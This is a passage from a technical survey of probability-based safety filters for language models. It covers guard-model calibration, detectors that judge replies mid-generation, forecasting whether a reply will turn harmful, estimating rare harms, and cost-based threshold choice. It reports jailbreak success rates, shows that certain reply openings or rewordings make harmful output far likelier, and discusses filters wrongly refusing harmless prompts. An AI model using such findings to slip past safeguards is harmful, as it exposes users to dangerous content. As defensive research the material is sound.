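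Prefix Probing with searched openings had F1 scores of 0.786 to 0.861 across eight models. Asking the same models whether each prompt was safe gave 0.829 to 0.867. A filter on the prompt's perplexity scored 0.234 to 0.369, although its fixed threshold may have put it at a disadvantage. Prefix Probing's best score was slightly above the 0.856 of the best dedicated guard models. On WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks, its highest reported score was 0.821, compared with 0.897 for the best guard.

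The check is appealing mainly because it takes little computation. The software can reuse its computations for the prompt, which cut the time for the check on Qwen2.5-72B from 0.204 seconds to 0.014 seconds.

Yang and colleagues also found that, for about 5% of the harmful prompts in one dataset, the model classified the request as unsafe when asked but gave a harmful answer when given the request alone. This is a reason not to rely on the model's ordinary behaviour.

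### Judging a reply while the model writes it

A jailbroken model sometimes gives harmful instructions and then adds a disclaimer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, turn this habit into a detector called SafeProbing. At randomly chosen points, the system takes the unfinished reply, adds "Note that this is", and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

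L = −(1/m) Σ ln P(dᵢ | prompt, reply so far, "Note that this is", d₁ … dᵢ₋₁)

Here d₁ to dₘ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". If L falls below a threshold, the system replaces the reply with a refusal. A threshold of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% per token.

The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that led to a safe outcome according to Llama Guard 3, averaged across three kinds of attack. The last column gives the number of harmless XSTest prompts that the system refused.

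| Model | Threshold | Safe outcomes | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra training | 2.0 | 93.1% | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 69.5% | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 87.4% | 17 |
| Mistral-7B, extra training | 2.0 | 97.8% | 11 |

Without any defence, the averages were about 18% for Qwen and 11% for Mistral. Mistral has weak safety training and complied with more than half of even the plain harmful requests, but it could still give a useful verdict on what it had written. A model may therefore be able to recognise dangerous content even if it is unlikely to refuse it.

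L depends a good deal on the exact wording of the statement. For Qwen's harmful replies to one kind of jailbreak, L averaged 0.58 with "illegal and unethical" but 2.28 with "against the law", which means nearly the same thing. At a threshold of 2.0, a filter using the second phrase would miss more than half of those replies. Using the same statement for every reply removes differences in wording between replies, but someone still has to choose how to word the statement.

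The timing of the check also matters. With the extra training, Qwen had safe outcomes on 28.8% of prompts from an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo when the system checked only the finished reply, hardly more than the 26.7% without a defence. Checking at 5% of the steps raised this to 93.1%. Some of the gain may come from more checks giving every reply, including harmless ones, more chances to cross the threshold. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal was strongest just after the model had written the harmful part and weakened as the reply went on. Their check assesses the text written so far, whereas ProbGuard estimates how the reply will end.

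### From a guard model's words to a score

A guard model normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", which gives an operator no threshold to adjust. The raw scores behind the two words provide one. If z(unsafe) and z(safe) are those scores, the verdict probability is

P(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / (exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe)))

If the two possible verdicts have raw scores of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so Hu and colleagues used that difference directly when they tested Llama Guard.

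*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a slightly different formula. The risk is the probability of the word that the guard wrote, or 1 minus that probability if the word was "safe". For example, a guard might give "safe" a probability of 0.5, "unsafe" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.2, and then write "safe". The first formula ignores the other tokens and gives a risk of 0.375, while the second counts them as "unsafe" and gives 0.5. A guard rarely gives other tokens much probability, so the two formulas usually give nearly the same risk.

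Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that these scores can change for reasons unrelated to harm. When the user's message was a single space, the original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5%. When the message was only the word "unsafe", that probability fell to 18.2%, although the word asks for nothing dangerous.

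They also asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge replies that consisted only of a space. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's request was safe, but 16.4% when it was unsafe. The blank reply was harmless in both cases, so the guard's verdict on it depended partly on the request. An operator who uses such a guard to check replies may block harmless answers to unsafe requests.

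### How far to trust the percentages

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks using the expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. WildGuard had the lowest average error when judging prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest when judging replies, at 11.4%. Most of the guards were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

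Jailbreaks made calibration worse, especially when the guards judged the prompts rather than the replies. WildGuard still had an F1 score of 0.928 on jailbreak prompts, but its ECE rose to 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. The original Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% for replies from Solar. The same percentage from a guard may therefore mean something quite different depending on the chatbot.

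Two corrections that take little compute helped in some cases. One is temperature scaling, in which developers use labelled examples to choose a temperature and divide the two raw scores by it. For a guard with only two possible verdicts, this changes neither the ranking of texts nor which verdict is more likely, so it cannot make the guard better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It divides each verdict's probability by the probability that the same verdict gets for a meaningless input, such as a space, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice answers works in much the same way. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% chance of being safe. If it gives some prompt 80%, the corrected figure is

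(0.80 / 0.905) / (0.80 / 0.905 + 0.20 / 0.095) = 0.30

The verdict changes from safe to unsafe, because the guard was less sure that the prompt was safe than it was about a blank.

| Guard and task | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard, replies | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
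| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards that judge prompts, but it often hurt those that judge replies. Temperature scaling was safer for replies, though it made MD-Judge worse. Liu and colleagues tuned the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. Tuning it on the operator's own data might work better. No correction brought any guard's average error below 10%.

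### Guards that reason first

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This tends to improve accuracy but can make the verdict's probability much less useful as a score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared verdicts with and without reasoning, using a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. With reasoning, the model caught an average of 76.9% of unsafe texts at the usual threshold of 0.5, but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a threshold high enough to limit false positives to 1%, it caught only 13.8% with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without.

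To see why, they interrupted the reasoning after each token and read off the verdict probability. In one example, the probability of an "unsafe" verdict on a safe text rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way. By the end, the model gave wrong verdicts about as much probability as right ones.

A threshold can't separate texts that have the same score. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 700 of 1,000 harmful texts and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, and lower scores to the rest. Flagging every text with a score of 1 catches 70% of the harmful texts at a false positive rate of 2%. If the false positive rate must stay below 1%, the operator has to flag nothing or choose among the tied texts at random. A low limit matters because most traffic is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct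 flags.

Chegini and colleagues saw the same pattern in checks for made-up answers, where a reasoning model caught 82.9% of the errors at the usual threshold but 35.4% when false positives were limited to 1%. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked less well than reading the token probabilities, and on several datasets it caught nothing at the 1% limit. Combining the scores from verdicts with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of both, but required running the guard twice.

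Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found even more extreme scores in a newer guard that reasons about text and images. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches). Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives its verdict without reasoning and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. ResponseGuard was slightly better than the reasoning guard at judging replies (an F1 of 0.773 against 0.766) and took 0.07 seconds per verdict instead of 10. The reasoning guard was better at judging prompts, mainly those with images.

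This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than Chegini and colleagues' does, because ResponseGuard is also built on a different model from the other guard and gets its score from a small added component instead of the probability of a word.

Na's results suggest that running the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts would do little to reveal the uncertainty that a single run can hide. When Na had the guard reason again about the same text, its verdict changed only 2.5% of the time, so for most texts the average would still be close to zero or one.

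### A likelihood signal or a classifier

These methods all use a probability from a language model, but they vary widely in how much they depend on what the model learned by predicting text. Ngo and colleagues' trigger phrases and the untrained version of SafeProbing use the model as it is. MULI adds weights learned from labelled prompts, and Prefix Probing searches for words that separate two labelled groups. A guard model has learned from labelled examples when to write "unsafe", so the filter would work just as well if its developers had trained it to write "red" and "green" instead.

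A guard model is therefore better understood as a classifier that reports its results as token probabilities. Its success is not evidence that harmful text has low probability under a language model. SafeProbing also becomes much like a classifier after its extra training, in which a copy of the model learns from replies labelled harmful or harmless. The copy then classifies the replies that the original model writes.

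A classifier's verdicts also depend on who labelled its training data. Chu and colleagues tested guard models on Taiwanese prompts, many of which used local slang. Llama Guard 3 caught 56.4% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. After they fine-tuned it on about 16,000 local prompts, it caught 94.0% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on prompts from other sources. Most false alarms from another guard model, Qwen3Guard, were on political subjects. In strict mode, it flagged a prompt that the Taiwanese annotators had labelled safe, a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

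## Estimating the chance that a response will turn harmful

A guard model that checks an unfinished reply usually judges only the text written so far. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reply that has reached "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a guard might pass it, although the next words will probably be harmful. Continuation risk is the chance that the reply ends up harmful, so it takes those next words into account.

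### A small tree of replies

Continuation risk is an average over all the ways a reply could end:

Cₖ = Σ P(R | x, Sₖ) × J(R), summed over every full response R

Since J is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, the sum is the total probability of all harmful responses. That total can be large even if each one is very unlikely.

In the invented example below, someone asks a chatbot how to get into a locked house. The chatbot's reply starts with "Sorry" (probability 0.7) or "Sure" (0.3).

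| Opening | Ending | Probability after the opening | Probability of the whole reply | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | A standard refusal | 0.9 | 0.63 | no |
| "Sorry" | Burglary instructions in one stock wording | 0.1 | 0.07 | yes |
| "Sure" | Advice to call a locksmith | 0.2 | 0.06 | no |
| "Sure" | Burglary instructions in any of 100 wordings | 0.008 each | 0.0024 each | yes |

After "Sure", the advice about a locksmith is 25 times as likely as any one version of the instructions. But the 100 versions have a combined probability of 0.8, so the continuation risk is 80%. After "Sorry", the risk is only 10%, even though that branch contains the most likely harmful reply in the tree. The probability of a particular text is therefore a poor guide to the risk at the point where the model began it.

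At each point in a response, the risk that it will turn harmful is the average of the risks after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the first token is either A, with probability 0.7 and a subsequent risk of 0.10, or B, with probability 0.3 and a subsequent risk of 0.80, then the risk before the first token is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31.

A real reply can end in too many ways to add up the probabilities of all the harmful endings, and sampling enough endings to estimate the total is too slow while a user is waiting. ProbGuard, built by Huang and colleagues, does the sampling during training instead.

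### How ProbGuard works

Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts, using replies from Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. The procedure has five steps:

1. Let one of these models write the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply.
2. Sample 16 continuations from that point, each up to 512 tokens long.
3. Have a judge model called CalibEval label each full reply safe or unsafe, and take the average. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25.
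4. For each token of the opening, take the 50 most likely candidates and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Replace each candidate with its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside ProbGuard, and average these embeddings, weighted by probability.
5. Train ProbGuard to predict the target from the prompt and the averaged embeddings.

Step 4 keeps information about the words the model might have written, which the text alone would lose. For example, if the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, ProbGuard receives 0.6 × e("Sure") + 0.4 × e("Sorry"), where e is a word's embedding. It receives the same input whichever word the model then writes.

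The training minimises

loss = −[C ln Ĉ + (1 − C) ln(1 − Ĉ)]

where C is the target and Ĉ is the prediction. If several openings look the same to ProbGuard but have different targets, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average of those targets. Random errors in individual targets therefore tend to cancel out.

In use, ProbGuard reads the probabilities for the first few tokens and returns a single number, without sampling any text. The software stops the reply if that number is above a threshold. The largest version processed 1,000 openings in 36.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a live conversation.

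### What ProbGuard's results show

On prompts from the PKU safety dataset, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0249 after Qwen3-8B had generated ten tokens. The best competing method, a guard that checks replies token by token, had 0.1151 and 0.0979. Across three models and three datasets, ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight.

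Huang and colleagues also tried six kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B, using 100 harmful prompts from each of two collections. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time on one collection and 38% on the other. When ProbGuard could stop a reply after ten tokens, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on either collection.

The calibration comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict this kind of target on prompts from the same three datasets. Most of the other methods classify only the text so far, so "safe" may be the correct label for ten harmless tokens even if the response later turns harmful.

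The output probabilities seem to matter less than the training targets. On Qwen3-8B, a version of ProbGuard that used the reply's tokens instead of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.0159, nearly as good as the full version's, and its ECE of 0.0179 was better. The probabilities helped more on Llama 3, where they lowered the Brier score from 0.0286 to 0.0227. Reading more of the reply made little difference, with a Brier score of 0.0174 after five tokens and 0.0157 after twenty. Much of the information may therefore come from the prompt, and a version that saw only the prompt would help test this.

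With 16 samples, each target can only be a multiple of one sixteenth, so an opening with a true risk of 1% gets a target of zero 85% of the time. Huang and colleagues compared these targets with ones based on 128 samples and found a typical difference of 0.07. Squaring that gives 0.005, so about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.0141 may be noise in the targets.

A more serious problem is that the targets depend on CalibEval's standard of harm. CalibEval's judgments matched the PKU dataset's labels 94% of the time, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 flagged between 39% and 49% of the responses that the dataset labels safe. Huang and colleagues count these as false alarms, but the three models may have been applying a stricter standard. A risk predicted to be 20% by CalibEval's standard might be much higher by another judge's.

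The jailbreak test also used only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure how often ProbGuard blocks harmless ones, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on separate PKU data, but they report no false positive rate for ProbGuard. The 5.8% rate in their results is for CalibEval. It is also unclear how well ProbGuard would work on larger models, since all three tested had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the jailbreak test used only one of them.

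### Forecasting from the text alone

ProbGuard needs fifty candidates for every token, which few commercial providers would supply. StreamGuard, developed by Kavumba and colleagues, predicts the risk of a harmful continuation from the text alone. Its training targets also come from 16 continuations of each opening, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. But StreamGuard learns the average risk for those four models, so its forecasts will be too high for a chatbot that refuses more often than they do.

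Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe replies. The largest version flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% altogether. A competing model trained to detect the point where a reply becomes unsafe flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. On harmless replies that resemble harmful ones, the false positive rate was 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for the competing model. Forecasting therefore improved detection modestly without raising the false positive rate. The guard models they timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than Llama 3 8B takes to generate one token.

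Other evidence suggests that a guard can judge many replies early, though perhaps not after ten tokens. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers that saw the first 30% of a reply achieved about 85% to 95% of their full-reply performance on a standard measure of detection. Their F1 scores were 0.53 to 0.54 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.70 with the full reply.

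### Why plain sampling misses rare harms

Sixteen continuations are far too few to estimate the chance of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies. Such harms still matter for popular chatbots. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If every reply had a 1-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, about 25,000 replies a day would be harmful.

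The table shows what plain sampling finds when the true probability is 1 in 100,000.

| Replies sampled | Expected number of harmful replies | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00016 | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

When ordinary sampling yields only one harmful reply per 100,000, even a million replies give an estimate of the harm rate with a standard error of about a third of its value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this scarcity of harmful examples makes training a forecaster for such harms just as hard.

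Models that look safe when tested on one reply per request seem to give harmful replies to many more requests when sampled repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

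The judge model may have flagged some of these replies by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of the requests would appear to get a harmful reply. But the judge found no harmful replies to 82% of the requests to Olmo, so its error rate on harmless replies is probably lower than one in 10,000, at least for Olmo.

Researchers have found ways to measure rare harms with less computation. These methods still require hundreds or thousands of replies per prompt, or a long search, so developers can use them before release but not during a conversation.

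### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Importance sampling makes a rare harm common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues sample replies from an unsafe version of the model, which they create by altering its internal activity to suppress refusals. If p(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model, q(x) its probability under the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then

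P(harm) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the unsafe version, with each harmful reply weighted by p(x) / q(x). The weight is computed from the difference between the reply's sequence scores under p and q. Although a sequence score alone is a poor way to detect harmful text, this difference corrects exactly for sampling replies from q instead of p.

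Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 times, the unsafe version does so half the time, and each harmful reply is 50,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Of 100 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/50,000, or 0.00002. The estimate from these 100 replies is 50 × 0.00002 / 100 = 0.00001, which matches the original model's true rate.

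In practice, the weights vary, which can make the estimate inaccurate. If the unsafe version rarely writes a harmful reply that the original model writes more often, most runs will miss that reply and underestimate the chance of harm, while an occasional run will include it with a huge weight and greatly overestimate the chance. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models similar, for instance by blending their probabilities or letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. In their tests, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

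They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewrite most likely to produce one. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for other wordings of the same request.

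To predict the worst case among n new requests, Angell and colleagues use

P(at least one request has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of requests with a risk of τ or less. If 99.9% of requests are below the limit, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new ones exceeds it is 63%. Their predictions were accurate on unseen requests, but these came from a random split of the rewrites, so most were probably new wordings of requests already in the other half. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests tracking the highest such risk during deployment, which could warn a developer that a model is getting close to a serious failure.

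### Other ways to reach rare replies

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by blending the model with an unsafe version in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies, then extend the trend to the original model. For example, if compliance is 10% when the original model makes up 60% of the blend and 1% when it makes up 70%, a tenfold drop for each further 10 percentage points gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

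On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling and also beat importance sampling. However, the test measured whether the method could pick out the prompts that had produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000, not whether its probabilities were accurate. The version of importance sampling used for comparison also lacked the refinements that Angell and colleagues use to keep the two models similar. The steady trend was observed rather than proved, and it may not hold for other models.

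Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method uses only the original model. It generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to group similar partial replies. It then copies partial replies from rare groups and drops some from common ones, so that each group gets about the same number of continuations. It adjusts the replies' weights to keep each group's total probability unchanged, which makes the estimate correct on average. Ideally, the method would group partial replies by how likely they are to turn harmful, but that likelihood is unknown, so it uses the model's internal states and later a toxicity score.

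In a test on a very small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.24 per 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples.

| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 |

The weighted ensemble was accurate on average, but the error in a single run could easily exceed the true rate. By this measure it was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while importance sampling was less efficient. Angell and colleagues found a much larger saving, tenfold to twentyfold, so the benefit probably depends a lot on the task and the choice of unsafe model.

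Importance sampling also did badly when the definition of harm changed after sampling. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate to 28.9 per 100,000. From the old samples, importance sampling estimated a rate of 12.1 and the weighted ensemble estimated 28.5. The model used for importance sampling had been tuned to produce the original kind of harm, so it rarely produced stories that counted as toxic only under the new definition.

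### Lower bounds from the tree

All of these estimates can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the true risk. The method searches the tree of possible replies and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. In the locked-house example, finding the stock instructions after "Sorry" and ten of the versions after "Sure" would prove that the risk is at least 0.07 + 10 × 0.0024 = 0.094. The true risk is 0.31, and further searching can raise this bound but not lower it.

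The search favours openings that are likely and whose internal states resemble those of harmful replies. If these criteria guide the search poorly, its lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply will be low but still valid. Plain sampling can't guarantee a valid bound, and it gives a lower bound of zero if it finds no harmful replies.

Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, they showed that the chance of a harmful reply was at least 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget put the chance between zero and 5.2%. Even when the two results are combined, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

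The guarantee covers the calculation, but not whether replies are correctly judged harmful. In most of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any word on a short list, so even a warning that named an ingredient would count. A lower bound on the chance of harm can show that a model is unsafe, but it can't show that the model is safe, because the true chance may be higher.

### Risk by first token

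Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measure how risk varies with the first token of a reply. For each prompt, they take the 100 most likely first tokens, force the model to start with each one, and sample 100 continuations. This can take 10,000 replies per prompt, so it is a way to study a model before release rather than a filter. The risk for the prompt as a whole is approximately

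Σ π(v) h(v), summed over the measured first tokens v

where π(v) is the probability of starting with v, rescaled so that the measured tokens sum to 1, and h(v) is the share of harmful replies after it.

For some harmful requests, replies that began with the most likely first token were never harmful. But at least one other opening led to harm half the time or more for 53.1% of these requests with Gemma 3, 68.1% with Gemma 4 and 34.5% with Qwen 3.8. A test that samples one reply per request would usually miss these openings.

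The model may rarely choose the openings that are most likely to lead to harm. For Gemma 4, the average risk on plain harmful requests was 14.2% when all 100 openings counted equally, but 3.5% when they were weighted by how often the model would use them. An opening that leads to harm 90% of the time but occurs once in 10,000 replies adds only 0.009 percentage points to the total risk. However, it becomes a serious danger if a user can make the model start that way.

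## Choosing a threshold: harm stopped against help lost

Whether to block a reply that has a 20% chance of turning harmful depends on how bad it is to let a harmful reply through and how bad it is to block a harmless one. Weighing these two errors against each other gives a simple rule for the threshold. The rule is harder to apply than it looks because harmful requests are rare, groups of users differ, and the chatbot would have refused many of the requests a filter catches even without the filter.

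### What each mistake costs

Let r be the probability that an output is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful output and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the output through has an expected cost of r × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − r) × B. Blocking is cheaper when r × M > (1 − r) × B, which rearranges to

r > B / (B + M)

If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false block, the filter should block anything with a risk above 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to measure how bad either error is on its own. Anyone who picks a threshold also picks a ratio, knowingly or not. A threshold of 20%, for example, makes sense only if a missed harm is four times as bad as a false block.

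The same reasoning supplies the constant c in the Neyman-Pearson test. If a share π of all texts is harmful, the filter should block text x when

q(x) / p(x) > (B / M) × (1 − π) / π

If letting a harmful text through is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and one text in 1,000 is harmful, then blocking a text is worthwhile only when it is at least about 53 times as likely under the harmful source as under the harmless one.

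The rule r > B / (B + M) needs calibrated probabilities, which guard models seldom provide. An operator with an uncalibrated score can try many thresholds on labelled examples, add up the losses from mistakes at each one, and choose the threshold with the smallest total. The examples need to contain harmful and harmless texts in realistic proportions, or the operator has to weight them to match those proportions.

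The right threshold also depends on what blocking means. In lexical simplification, it means keeping the original word, so a false block only deprives the reader of an easier word. If a misleading replacement does nine times as much damage as a useful one does good, the filter should reject any replacement with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Hayakawa and colleagues cut harmful replacements to 10% of all items, without weighing damage against benefit in this way. For fine-tuned Qwen in German, this reduced harmful replacements by 41 percentage points and useful ones by 22. The reduction is worthwhile if a harmful replacement does more than about half as much damage as a useful one does good, although removing the last few points of harm may have sacrificed more benefit per point than this average suggests.

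Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *MultiRisk* that a refusal is worse for a provider than an added warning, because it inconveniences users more and may drive them away. If a missed harm is only three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for refusing rises to 25%. The threshold also varies with the kind of harm. For something 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it is 0.01%, and few scores are accurate enough to use at that level. ProbGuard was trained on targets that were multiples of one sixteenth, so it probably can't distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 1%.

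A third possibility is to send doubtful cases to a stronger check, such as a larger model or a person. Suppose B is 1, M is 19, and the check costs 0.1 per case, catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Sending an output to the check has an expected cost of

0.1 + r × 0.1 × 19 + (1 − r) × 0.02

Running the second check gives the lowest expected loss when r is between 0.7% and 31%. Letting the output through is better below that range, and blocking it without a check is better above it. The first filter can therefore flag outputs at 0.7% instead of 5%, because most of its false alarms now lead only to a check. The calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first filter's score, which is often untrue.

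A filter can be worth using even if most of what it blocks is harmless. GPT-4o's less confident answers to medical exam questions were right 66% of the time. Deleting them all would still be better if letting a wrong answer through did more than about twice as much harm as deleting a right one, which is plausible in medicine.

### A million prompts

To see how much the rarity of harmful prompts matters, suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful. Its operator uses MULI, Hu and colleagues' detector based on the first token of the reply. If MULI does as well as it did on the ToxicChat test set, the results are as follows.

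| False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Extra false alarms per extra harmful prompt caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 425 | 999 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 812 | 9,990 | 7.5% | 23 |
| 10% | 983 | 99,900 | 1.0% | 525 |

Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 387 more harmful prompts but flags 8,991 more harmless ones, or 23 for each extra harmful prompt caught (last column). This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful prompt is more than 23 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Raising the rate further, to 10%, is worthwhile only if missing a harmful prompt is more than 525 times as bad.

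MULI's flags were correct far more often on the ToxicChat test because about 7% of the test prompts are toxic (362 out of 5,083). At a false positive rate of 1%, MULI made about 294 correct flags and 47 false ones, so 86% of its flags were correct. At the same threshold, 7.5% of its flags are correct in the million prompts. Accuracy is also a poor guide. MULI's best accuracy on ToxicChat was 97.7%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 92.9% there and 99.9% on the million prompts.

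Hu and colleagues argue that even a false positive rate of 5% would be unacceptable, and suggest judging detectors by how much they catch at rates such as 0.1%. Measuring performance at such low rates takes a lot of data. MULI's four false alarms at the 0.1% limit are consistent with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.2%, so the 999 false alarms in the table could be as few as about 200 or as many as about 2,200.

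The AUC doesn't show any of this because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they can change the AUC by at most 0.01. Suppose one detector catches 90% of harmful prompts with no false positives, and this share rises steadily to 100% as the false positive rate increases. Another catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, then stays at 96%. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but the second is useless to an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.5%.

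Among real guard models, too, the one with the higher AUC may not catch more harmful requests when false positives must be rare. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested several on 647 harmful requests that hinted at their aim without stating it. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.96 and gpt-oss-safeguard 0.86, but with false positives limited to 1%, gpt-oss-safeguard caught slightly more requests, 59% against 54%. That small difference is uncertain because gpt-oss-safeguard's scores bunch so tightly near 1 that many verdicts changed from run to run. Still, WildGuard's much higher AUC clearly did not give it a similar advantage at the 1% limit.

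### Guarantees from a calibration set

An operator may not know the costs but still want to promise that harm will stay below some limit. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps such a promise on average. To limit the harm that gets through a filter, it works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled cases of the kind the filter will meet. These form the calibration set.
2. For a given threshold, give a case a loss of 1 if it is harmful and would get through, and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can only lower the losses or leave them unchanged.
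3. Add up the losses at each possible threshold.
4. Add 1 to each total, as if there were one more case and it had gone wrong, and divide by n + 1.
5. Choose the most lenient threshold at which the result is no higher than the limit.

If k harmful cases get through and the limit is β, the condition is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ β

With 100 cases and a limit of 10%, at most nine harmful cases may get through, because nine gives 10/101, which is just under 10%, and ten gives 11/101, which is just over. The simplification filter let through ten harmful replacements per 100 items, so it would narrowly miss this guarantee.

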